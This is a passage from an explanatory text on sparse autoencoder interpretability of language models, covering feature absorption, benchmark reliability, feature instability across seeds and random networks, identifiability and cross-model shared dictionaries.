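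In Gemma, the missing information was still present and the model still used it, but the dictionary represented it in the "short" latent instead of the main S latent. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the S probe was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as strong on "short" as the main latent, so it contributed roughly as much. Setting it to zero affected the model's choice of the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before zeroing it.

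Some ways of dividing a concept don't cause this problem. One dictionary had separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L", and anyone who finds both can add them together to detect the letter. Absorption scatters the exceptions over latents for individual words, so a researcher who looks at what activates the main latent never sees them. This hardly matters for spelling. But a latent that seemed to detect deception could fail to activate on some kinds of deception for the same reason, and nobody would have a list of correct answers to check it against.

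Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including those for Llama and Qwen. They think their count is too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely off and one other latent clearly takes over. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

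### The right letter in the wrong place

Absorption lowers recall, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that low precision is often the bigger problem on the same task. They tested 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B on all 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. For each letter and autoencoder, they chose the most specific latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. They counted it as a match if at least 70% of the tokens that activated it began with the letter.

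Of the 936 combinations of dictionary and letter, only 5% were matches. In another 55%, the latent covered the letter and no other letter, but was also active on many other tokens. In most of the rest, it covered other letters too, or no suitable latent existed. Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead also gave matches in only 5% of combinations. A probe on the same activations identified the first letter correctly 95.8% of the time, so the activations did contain this information.

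In the group of 55%, the typical latent was active on 97% of the letter's tokens, but its total number of active tokens was 2.7 times the number the letter has. For a letter with 100 tokens, the latent would be active on 270 tokens, of which 97 would be correct, giving a precision of about 0.36.

Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, and the latent for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Each letter's latent was active on 25 to 90% of the tokens with the letter in second but not first place, compared with 3 to 27% of those with the letter in neither. Zhang and colleagues summarise the latents' concept as roughly "the letter near the start", but none of the simple descriptions they tried reached an F1 above 0.65 on the whole vocabulary.

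Most of the tokens that these latents missed were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber". The probe was right on only 36% of the missed tokens, compared with 97% of the tokens that the latents covered. The model seems to represent the first letter of these words weakly, so no dictionary could have done much better.

Testing features on a balanced sample, as is common, would have hidden the low precision. Suppose 5,000 of the 168,964 tokens begin with "b", and a latent is active on 4,850 of them and on 8,650 others. Its precision is 4,850/13,500, or 0.36. Now suppose a balanced sample has 1,000 tokens that begin with "b" and 1,000 that don't. The latent would be active on about 970 of the first group and, because it is active on 5.3% of tokens that don't begin with "b", about 53 of the second. Its precision would then be 970/1,023, or 0.95. The precision is higher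 because the balanced sample contains far fewer of the tokens on which the latent is wrongly active.

Descriptions of latents also score higher on balanced samples. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a rule for the tokens that activated the latent for "b". The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens sampled in fixed proportions, but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Balanced samples are still useful for comparing two detectors, but they can't show what fraction of a detector's positives will be false when the concept is rare.

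Adjusting the number of active latents doesn't solve the problem. The table gives averages over the 26 letters for three top-k dictionaries with about 65,000 latents each. The second column is the share of a letter's tokens on which only a more specific latent was active.

| Active latents per token | Taken over by specific latents | Precision of the main latent | F1 of the main latent |
|---|---|---|---|
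| 40 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Absorption is common with 40 active latents. It disappears with 640, but the main latent for one letter is then active on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. The middle setting is the best of the three, but its precision is only 0.42.

These dictionaries also don't fully fit the account of absorption as a specific latent replacing a general one. In one of them, the latent for S missed 682 words that begin with S, and a single latent for "st" was active on 306 of these. But the "st" latent also responded to tokens such as "estanding", so it doesn't detect a special case of beginning with S. Typically, about half the tokens that activated such a latent didn't begin with the letter. The saving in the worked example explains why absorption is advantageous, but real latents overlap less neatly than "short"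 and "starts with S".

A dictionary can capture a concept even when no single latent matches it well. In a sparse autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose temperatures lie along a line and the concept is "lukewarm". No single boundary separates lukewarm from both cold and hot, but a latent for "warmer than cold" and another for "cooler than hot" are both active only for lukewarm temperatures. Zhang and colleagues prove when one latent can identify a concept and when several together can. In an artificial example with a concept surrounded by others, one latent reached an F1 of 0.41 and seven together reached 0.89. This doesn't explain poor matches for first letters, because each letter's probe also uses a single flat boundary and the probes identify the letters well.

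### Dictionaries compared with probes

First letters are an unusual concept, and a sparse autoencoder might do better on others. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. In one test, k-sparse probing, a logistic probe is trained to detect a concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession, using only k latents. If one latent represents the concept, the probe should do well with k = 1.

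The original version uses five datasets, and a later version uses 113. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that a widely used dictionary with about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B has an average accuracy on the 113 datasets of 76.3% with one latent and 80.0% with five. According to Delisle and Tan, *SAEBench* found that reconstructing activations better with the same number of active latents did not reliably improve a dictionary's detection of concepts.

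The test with 113 datasets builds on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents are better for detecting concepts than the activations they come from. The encoder computes latents from the activation, so they can't contain information the activation lacks, but they could still help in difficult conditions. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights to adjust, so with few examples or some wrong labels, it can easily fit accidents of the data. Choosing from a list of ready-made latents makes this less likely. If the latents are invariant features, a detector built from them should also keep working on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

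According to Chanin's summary, probes on sparse autoencoder latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations when examples were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. He adds that a 2025 Google DeepMind report reached similar conclusions on a safety-related task, detecting harmful intent. According to the report's title, the team was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

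The failure on unfamiliar inputs matters most for finding invariant features, and absorption might be part of the cause. For example, the training examples for "starts with S" might include "sand" and "sun", and the test examples might include "short". A probe restricted to one latent would pick the main S latent, and would fail on "short" if absorption keeps that latent from firing. A probe on the activation could still use the S direction, which is present in all three words. If this explanation is right, the model has a more invariant feature than the dictionary does.

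Zhang and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs differently, using activations from an image model. They trained sparse autoencoders on ten classes of picture, including the tench, a freshwater fish, and then trained others without the tench. With tench in the training data, the best top-k latent detected it with an F1 of 0.98. Without it, the best combination of latents still reached 0.80. In dictionaries with an L1 penalty, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74, and the lower score reflected a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. So latents learned from other pictures can detect many examples of a new concept, but they also miss many. Across the classes, a linear classifier on the original activations scored about 0.998, while the best combinations of latents averaged 0.90 with top-k dictionaries and 0.75 with an L1 penalty. This comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it was scored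 on the same pictures it was trained on.

### Detecting a concept or discovering it

Supporters of sparse autoencoders can reply that these comparisons use dictionaries for the wrong job, since dictionaries were meant for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label. On this view, a latent is useful if it helps a researcher notice a concept, even if it doesn't detect that concept accurately, because the researcher can then collect labels and train a probe.

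Imprecise latents can still suggest ideas to test. A latent with a precision of 0.36 for words that begin with "b" is a poor detector, but it suggests that the model represents letters near the start of a word, which few people would have thought to test. HypotheSAEs, a method for comparing sets of texts, also uses latents only as a starting point.

Zhang and colleagues looked for concepts that no single latent expresses. They took 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance, and had a language model describe the tokens that activated both. For 31% of the pairs, the description scored an F1 above 0.7 on held-out tokens. In one pair, one latent responded to ancient names and places, such as Hadrian and Pompeii, and the other to words for outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Both were active on words about ancient times. In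 a less obvious pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for sorting and arranging. Both were active on verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete".

The 31% may be too high, because these descriptions were tested on samples in fixed proportions, which favour broad rules. Six of the pairs had no describable pattern in common, even though the latents in one of them were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

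The reply is therefore reasonable within limits. But if a latent serves only to suggest a concept, we can't trust its label or its activity on a new input until someone has checked it against examples. The reply also doesn't help a developer who wants to monitor a model with latents directly. Discovery can miss concepts too, as the latents for Goodfire's rhyme manifold showed.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

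Detection tests don't show whether a latent has the effect its definition implies. RAVEL, a test introduced by Huang and colleagues in 2024 and included in *SAEBench*, checks this by intervening on facts about entities such as cities. For example, Paris has a country, a continent and a language, and a feature for one of these attributes should control only that attribute.

Suppose a researcher wants the model to place Paris in Japan and changes the latents that seem to represent its country. The edit succeeds if the model now says that Paris is in Japan and its other attributes stay the same, so that people there still speak French. If 90 of 100 such edits change the country but 60 of them also change the language, the latents have a strong effect but poor isolation. They probably represent something like "Frenchness", which covers both attributes. A detector could miss this because, for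 most cities, the country and the language predict each other.

RAVEL scores the intended effect ("cause") and the absence of side effects ("isolation"), and combines the two scores into a measure of disentanglement. On the same dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin reports 0.68 for the intended effect and 0.71 for disentanglement. Editing the latents can often change one attribute without disturbing others, but failures are common.

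Beyond simple facts like these, the side effect to worry about is incoherent text. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of feature on four language models, using 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The researchers raised the value of a feature, such as one for references to Paris, and measured how often the model then wrote about Paris. A language model judged whether the text was still coherent and relevant to the prompt.

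For simple, concrete concepts, the logit lens did better than sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors. It works like the Jacobian lens without J, applying the model's output matrix W directly to an activation. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the other methods did worse because probes and steering vectors pick up accidental correlations in their examples, and the labels of sparse autoencoder latents are often wrong. The logit lens avoids both problems because each of its directions belongs to a particular token from the start, but this also limits the concepts it can express. Success varied between features and between models, and interventions often damaged the text so much that asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

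*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders using a benchmark for steering. A language model writes the benchmark's examples, with instructions to bring in a given concept without using the words of the concept's definition, so that a method can't succeed by matching words alone. According to Chanin, the result showed that steering with sparse autoencoders worked less well than prompting or the difference of means.

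Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, answer that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose and label the latents, steering came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. This suggests that dictionaries contain useful directions and that much of the difficulty is in finding them and describing them correctly. The result supports the claim that the right latent can steer a model well, but because the improvement came from supervision, it gives little support to the idea that a dictionary makes human definitions unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen call their result a partial rebuttal. They also report that when they left out the supervised steps, the chosen latents still had surprisingly strong effects of the kind their labels described.

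### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

Researchers improve sparse autoencoders by making many small changes and keeping those that raise scores on tests such as those in *SAEBench*. Chanin, who contributed to *SAEBench*, checked whether these scores are reliable.

He first ran each test five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores is noise in the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because s is estimated from only five runs, a difference has to exceed 2.78 times this amount, or about 3.93 × s, to be reliable at the usual 95% level. For RAVEL's measure of the intended effect, s is 0.019, so two dictionaries' scores have to differ by more than about 0.075.

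Two of the tests in the table involve switching off latents. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, then switch off the latents most associated with gender to see whether the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents that matter most for one profession and check whether only the probe for that profession gets worse.

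| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| k-sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, intended effect | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

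In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score, so a single run can hardly distinguish a typical dictionary from one that scores nearly zero.

A test can give precise scores without measuring how good a dictionary is, so Chanin tracked the scores during training, when they should rise. With 500 latents switched off, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell instead. He also built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 dictionaries on them, so that he could calculate how closely each dictionary's directions matched the true ones. Dictionaries that matched better generally had higher accuracy in k-sparse probing, but scores for targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting had almost no correlation with the quality of the match. On spurious correlation removal, also at its usual setting,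 a perfect dictionary made from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

The remaining tests can distinguish very different dictionaries but often can't distinguish similar ones. One researcher trained four variants of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance could explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The other three were k-sparse probing on the 113 datasets with one latent and with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On several of the remaining scores, including RAVEL's intended effect, a different variant won in each of the three training runs, so the winner of a single run would have depended on luck.

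These findings cast less doubt on comparisons between dictionaries and ordinary probes than on claims that a new type of sparse autoencoder matches human concepts better than the last, especially claims that rest on one training run. The test that the audit found most reliable was based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who asked whether latents beat a quite different method. That question is easier to settle than whether one dictionary is slightly better than another.

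Chanin's audit can't show how the tests treat concepts that lie on curves, because its artificial activations are sums of separate directions. It also couldn't check RAVEL against known directions, because RAVEL needs a real language model with facts to change. Even the most reliable test can give near-perfect scores to dictionaries whose directions are inaccurate. In the artificial data, a probe with 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy in almost every trained dictionary, although the average cosine between the dictionary's directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. The probe sets its own threshold for each latent, so its accuracy doesn't fall when a latent is active far too often or a direction is well off the true one, as long as the two groups of examples can still be told apart.

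## Would the same search find the same features again, or find them in an untrained network?

A sparse autoencoder can produce latents with convincing labels even for an untrained network. Training the autoencoder again can also produce different latents. Researchers check for both problems by repeating the search on networks with random weights, from new starting points, and on other trained networks.

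### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Word embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
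| Before training | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised | Random, matched to the trained model | Random, matched to the trained model |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, matched to the trained model |
| Control | Fresh noise at every token | Learned |

"Matched" means the random numbers had the same average and variance as the trained weights they replaced. For each dictionary, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labelled 100 latents and then took the fuzzing test on highlighted words.

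In the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Reconstruction scores were also similar for the trained and random versions. In the smallest models, labels scored lower for the random networks than for the trained ones. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one by its label scores.

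The control keeps all the trained weights except the embeddings and gives a word a different embedding each time it appears. This change alone is enough to prevent good label scores, so such scores seem to depend more on words having consistent embeddings than on anything the network has learned. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers" in texts about tennis clubs, sports shoes and medical simulators. A label that names the word would predict this latent's activity well, even though the latent doesn't distinguish the word's meanings.

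Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. Language may already have the sparse structure that dictionaries look for, and random layers may preserve it. If the input is x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero, then a layer that multiplies x by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change but the strengths do not, so a dictionary could find the same latents after the random layer as before it.

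The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they are. When the researchers fed structureless noise into a small random network, sparse autoencoders could describe its outputs almost as sparsely as they described its outputs for structured inputs. The experiments support both explanations but don't show which matters more in language models. In chess, where useful concepts don't have to be rare, Karvonen and colleagues had found that dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

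Entropy did separate trained language models from random ones. It was calculated over the tokens that activate a latent, so it is low for a latent that responds to only one or a few tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, and stayed low in random models. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control's latents had high entropy and poor labels. Only the trained models had latents that both responded to many different tokens and had labels that predicted their activations well.

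### Different starting weights, different latents

Before training, a sparse autoencoder's weights are random numbers generated from a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

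The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing between dictionaries with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder's weights and once for the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

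Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 in a detection test, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A researcher who trains a single dictionary will therefore miss some features that a second run would find.

Two dictionaries can score almost the same on the usual tests while having few latents in common. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents closely matched one in the reference when the dictionary was trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% did when it was trained on 50 million. Yet all these dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, and probes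 that used a single latent were about equally accurate.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had a latent with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table gives results for several types of dictionary with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU dictionaries learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

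| Type | Active latents per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the model is different, the dictionaries are smaller, and a match required only similar decoder directions. The dictionaries with an L1 penalty were by far the most reproducible but explained the least variation. In the main top-k setting, more training reduced the unstable fraction until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

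Unstable latents also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active. This still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones did. Labels for unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often (38.9%, compared with 11.3% for stable latents).

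The researchers then repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer latents were stable, but labels for the random network's latents could still score highly, so stability distinguished the trained network from the random one more clearly than label scores did.

### A region that recurs when its latents do not

An unstable latent might be an accident of one run, or each run might be dividing up the same subspace of activation space in its own way. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by adding multiples of certain directions. Two directions that don't lie along the same line span a plane, and many other pairs span the same plane.

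Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that unstable latents from different runs share subspaces. The main directions among one run's unstable latents described a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. However, these subspaces are large, with an effective dimension 59 to 65% of the layer's, compared with 80 to 81% for stable latents. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction on average, so some overlap is unavoidable.

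An artificial example makes the explanation more plausible. The researchers created 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 free to point anywhere and the other 20 confined to a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight of these directions. Top-k dictionaries recovered the 80 free directions in almost every run, but latents for the crowded plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that crowding can cause instability, though not that it causes all the instability in language models.

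### When do the data fix one answer?

A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible answer. For dictionaries, the basic obstacle is rotation. The French sports text used earlier has the activation (2, 1). With the directions (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for sport, its strengths are 2 and 1. Now turn both directions by the same angle, to (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 1 and 2 reconstruct the same activation:

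1 × (0.8, −0.6) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1)

The French legal text, (2, −1), has strengths of 2.2 and 0.4 in the turned dictionary. Both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, but in the turned one, neither strength is the same for the two French texts. In general, for any rotation R,

Dz = (DRᵀ)(Rz)

because RᵀR leaves every list of numbers unchanged. Reconstruction error alone therefore can't tell a dictionary from its rotated versions.

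A sparsity penalty can determine which directions the search finds. If every activation is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the original directions need a total strength of 1 each time, while the turned ones need 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so an L1 penalty is lower for the original directions. But if the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, as they might be for the time of day, and there is one latent for each end of each axis, the average total strength is 4/π, or about 1.27, however the axes are turned. The average penalty is then the same for all of these directions, so which ones the search finds can depend on the seed.

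An equivalence class is the set of answers that the evidence cannot distinguish. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 theorem by Locatello and colleagues showing that unsupervised recovery of underlying factors is impossible without additional structure. For example, suppose two independent factors, a and b, both follow a standard normal distribution. The mixtures 0.8a − 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.8b are also independent and follow the same distribution, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is the original. Similarly, the loss in contrast-consistent search couldn't distinguish truth from an arbitrary property of the question.

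The theorem does not rule out sparse autoencoders, because they assume additional structure. According to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026), proofs that such methods recover the true directions typically assume that features are sparse, their strengths are independent and their directions don't overlap too much. Language constantly violates the independence assumption. For example, "short" never occurs without "starts with S", and this kind of dependence leads to feature absorption.

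Training might also fail to find the best solution even if there is only one. Paulo and Belrose blame the loss, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change can improve. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, under four conditions, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data will come to agree with one trained on all of it as the data grow. Both runs must have the same objective, their losses must converge to the same values, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. A low match rate doesn't show which condition has failed, or whether there is just too little data.

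Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, with every claim, the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they have in mind, and the equivalence class that their evidence leaves open. "This is the model's French feature" might become "this latent predicts whether new texts are French, and we can't distinguish it from other directions in the same plane". They give sparse shift autoencoders as an example of how evidence can narrow the class. These autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in unknown ways, and under certain assumptions they recover each concept that varies, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them. The same problem arose when French texts were all about sport and English texts were all about law.

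Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability methods by measurable success at a task. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to detect French texts, since any direction that works will do. Uniqueness matters for stronger claims, such as that the model has separate features for language and topic, or that a list of latents is complete.

### The same features in other networks

A feature that appears in several networks can't be an accident of one network's weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), an early comparison, examined five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across models. But one network might represent a concept with a single neuron and another with a mixture of neurons, so comparing neurons one by one could miss it.

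Crosscoders allow for such differences. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on several sets of activations at once, for example from different models. Each latent stands for the same thing in every model but has a separate direction in each. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find out how fine-tuning changed a model.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to unrelated models, each of which can also use the dictionary on its own. The researchers trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents for four base models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. These models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched stretches of tokens that cover the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In about half of the training steps, the method scales the models' scores so that no model dominates,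 then adds them up to select the 128 active latents. In the rest, it uses the scores of one randomly chosen model to select the latents for all four. The loss trains each model's latent strengths to reconstruct its own activation and those of the other three.

When each model chose its latents alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. To test whether the latents meant the same thing in different models, the researchers correlated each latent's strengths across models on the same text:

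| What they compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Single entries of different models' activations, best matches | 0.14 |
| Separate dictionaries for different models, best matches | 0.45 |
| Separate dictionaries for one model with different seeds, best matches | 0.77 |
| The shared dictionary, each model choosing alone | 0.79 |

In the third row, two dictionaries for the *same* model, Qwen, reach only 0.77, so some of the disagreement between models in the second row must come from the dictionaries. The third row is based on only one pair of dictionaries. In the last row, some of the agreement comes from training, which directly rewards it. In an earlier version of the experiment with less data, removing the reward for reconstructing other models lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70.

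Rare latents are a useful test because a dictionary could score well on average by matching only common features. Ognev and colleagues report latents that were active on only 20 to 99 of 100,000 positions and had exactly the same 15 strongest positions in all four models. They chose these examples because the latents matched across models, so the examples show that rare shared latents exist but not how common they are. They also found 925 latents, mostly rare and 3.4% of those measured, whose strengths had almost no correlation across models.

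The researchers also froze the dictionary and added new models, training only an encoder and decoder for each. In four tests, they left out one of the original models and then added it this way. The frozen dictionary explained 97 to 98% as much of the added model's variation as that model's own dictionary did. This is better evidence than joint training because the latents existed before the new model was added. However, the new model's encoder still learned partly from latents selected using the original models.

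### Shared features or shared text?

The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, may explain such agreement. As Ognev and colleagues summarize it, models trained on similar data may learn to arrange their inputs in similar ways. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, which examines models of different kinds of data, Koepke and colleagues (2026) dispute how far this convergence goes. Ognev and colleagues treat the hypothesis as background and claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

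The models might also share latents because language models learn from similar collections of web pages and researchers compare them on identical passages. If a passage contains a DNA sequence, a latent for DNA would be useful in every dictionary. Even random networks give each word a fairly consistent activation, so four untrained models might well share latents for single words. Single-word latents can't explain everything in the shared dictionary, since for a typical latent the most common token made up only 12% of the 50 strongest positions. But words with similar spellings or embeddings could still group together without training. Building a shared dictionary for untrained versions of the same four models would show how much agreement to expect from the text alone.

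The search method can also cause different runs to agree. As the French example showed, an L1 penalty can favour combined latents over the general feature that the model uses. Every seed could then find the same combined latents, and so could every network whose activations have the same layout. The result would be reproducible but would misdescribe all of the networks.

A latent can be active on the same text in two models without having the same effect in both, so it helps to compare effects too. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each label fitted its latent in each model. Scores based on when the latent is active had correlations above 0.9 between models, but the correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which concerns the latent's effect on the output.

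## Must a property that can be stated in words exist inside the network?

OpenAI's researchers never found a San Francisco neuron in CLIP, although the model could often recognise photographs of the city. If a capable network had to have a separate counterpart for every property people can describe, this failure would only mean that the researchers hadn't searched well enough. One argument shows that the network must contain something, but it doesn't prove that every such property has its own counterpart.

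### What a correct answer proves

Suppose a model always answers correctly when someone asks whether a text is in French. Each layer receives only the numbers that the previous layer passes on, so the answer can depend on the input only through those numbers. Let h(x) be all the activations of one layer, at every token, let g be everything the later layers do with them, and let c(x) be the right answer. Then

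c(x) = g(h(x))

If a model answers a French text and an English text differently, their activations must differ, so the network must contain information that distinguishes the two texts.

The argument also works, in a weaker form, for a model that makes mistakes. Finding out whether a text has a property that half of all texts have takes one bit of information. If the model is right 90% of the time, the activations must contain at least

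1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The argument doesn't show that a concept is in the network in any of the other three senses. The function g can be as complicated as the rest of the model, so a linear readout may not be able to replace it. The concept also needn't have a dedicated unit, since a rotation can mix all the neurons without changing any answer. Replacing all the activations for a French text with those for an English one would change the answer, but it would also change the topic, the length and everything else, so it doesn't show that the model uses a feature for French that could change independently.

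Correct answers also provide evidence only about the activations the model computes while answering. A model that can identify whether a sentence has an even number of letters might count the letters only when asked.

### Would any good learner find the same abstractions?

In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that most details of a physical system don't affect things far away, and that human concepts roughly describe the few that do. For example, a room contains a huge number of air molecules, but someone outside who wants to predict how the air will push on the door needs to know little more than the air's pressure. Wentworth therefore expects many different kinds of learner to arrive at similar concepts.

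A coin shows how this could work. Suppose nothing is known about a coin's bias, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After n flips with k heads, the probability that the next flip is heads is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 7 heads in 10 flips, the best prediction for the probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or about 0.67. Those 7 heads could have occurred in 120 different orders, and the best prediction is the same for all of them. Any learner that predicts well has to track the number of heads, or something equivalent to it, but can forget the order.

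"Most of the flips were heads" and "the third flip was heads" are equally easy to state, but only the first helps to predict this coin. The hypothesis therefore gives us reason to expect features for properties that help to predict many other things, but not for every property that can be stated. Whether a text has an even number of letters is a poor candidate, but whether it is in French is a good one because that affects nearly every word that follows.

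The best prediction also doesn't determine how a learner stores what it keeps. One network could hold the number of heads in a single neuron, and another could spread it over fifty. Even if Wentworth is right, different learners may store the same information in different directions or neurons.

### How the choice of coordinates changes what is readable

The same information can be easy to read from one set of numbers and impossible to read linearly from another. For example, let a and b each be 1 or −1, and let the concept be "a differs from b".

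| a | b | ab | Does a differ from b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | no |

No linear readout of (a, b) can compute the answer to this question, for the same reason that none could detect "exactly one of two neurons is on". But if the activation is (a, b, ab), the linear readout −ab gives 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no". The third number adds no information, since it is the product of the first two.

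With all three numbers, every yes-or-no property of a and b can be read. For example, (1 + a + b + ab)/4 is 1 when a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. This would be useful when any combination might be needed later in the network. But extending it to n properties takes one number for every group of them, which is 1,023 for ten properties and more than a million for twenty.

### Do language models store arbitrary combinations?

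Sam Marks thought it absurd that language models would make such combinations readable when they had no use for them. He reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on LessWrong, that he set out to disprove the idea and ended up supporting it. (XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two properties holds, so it is the same concept as "a differs from b".)

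Marks took true and false statements about cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 13B. A probe could tell with near-perfect accuracy whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. A model has no obvious use for this information. Other combinations gave similar results, including one based on whether a text ended in "banana" or "shed".

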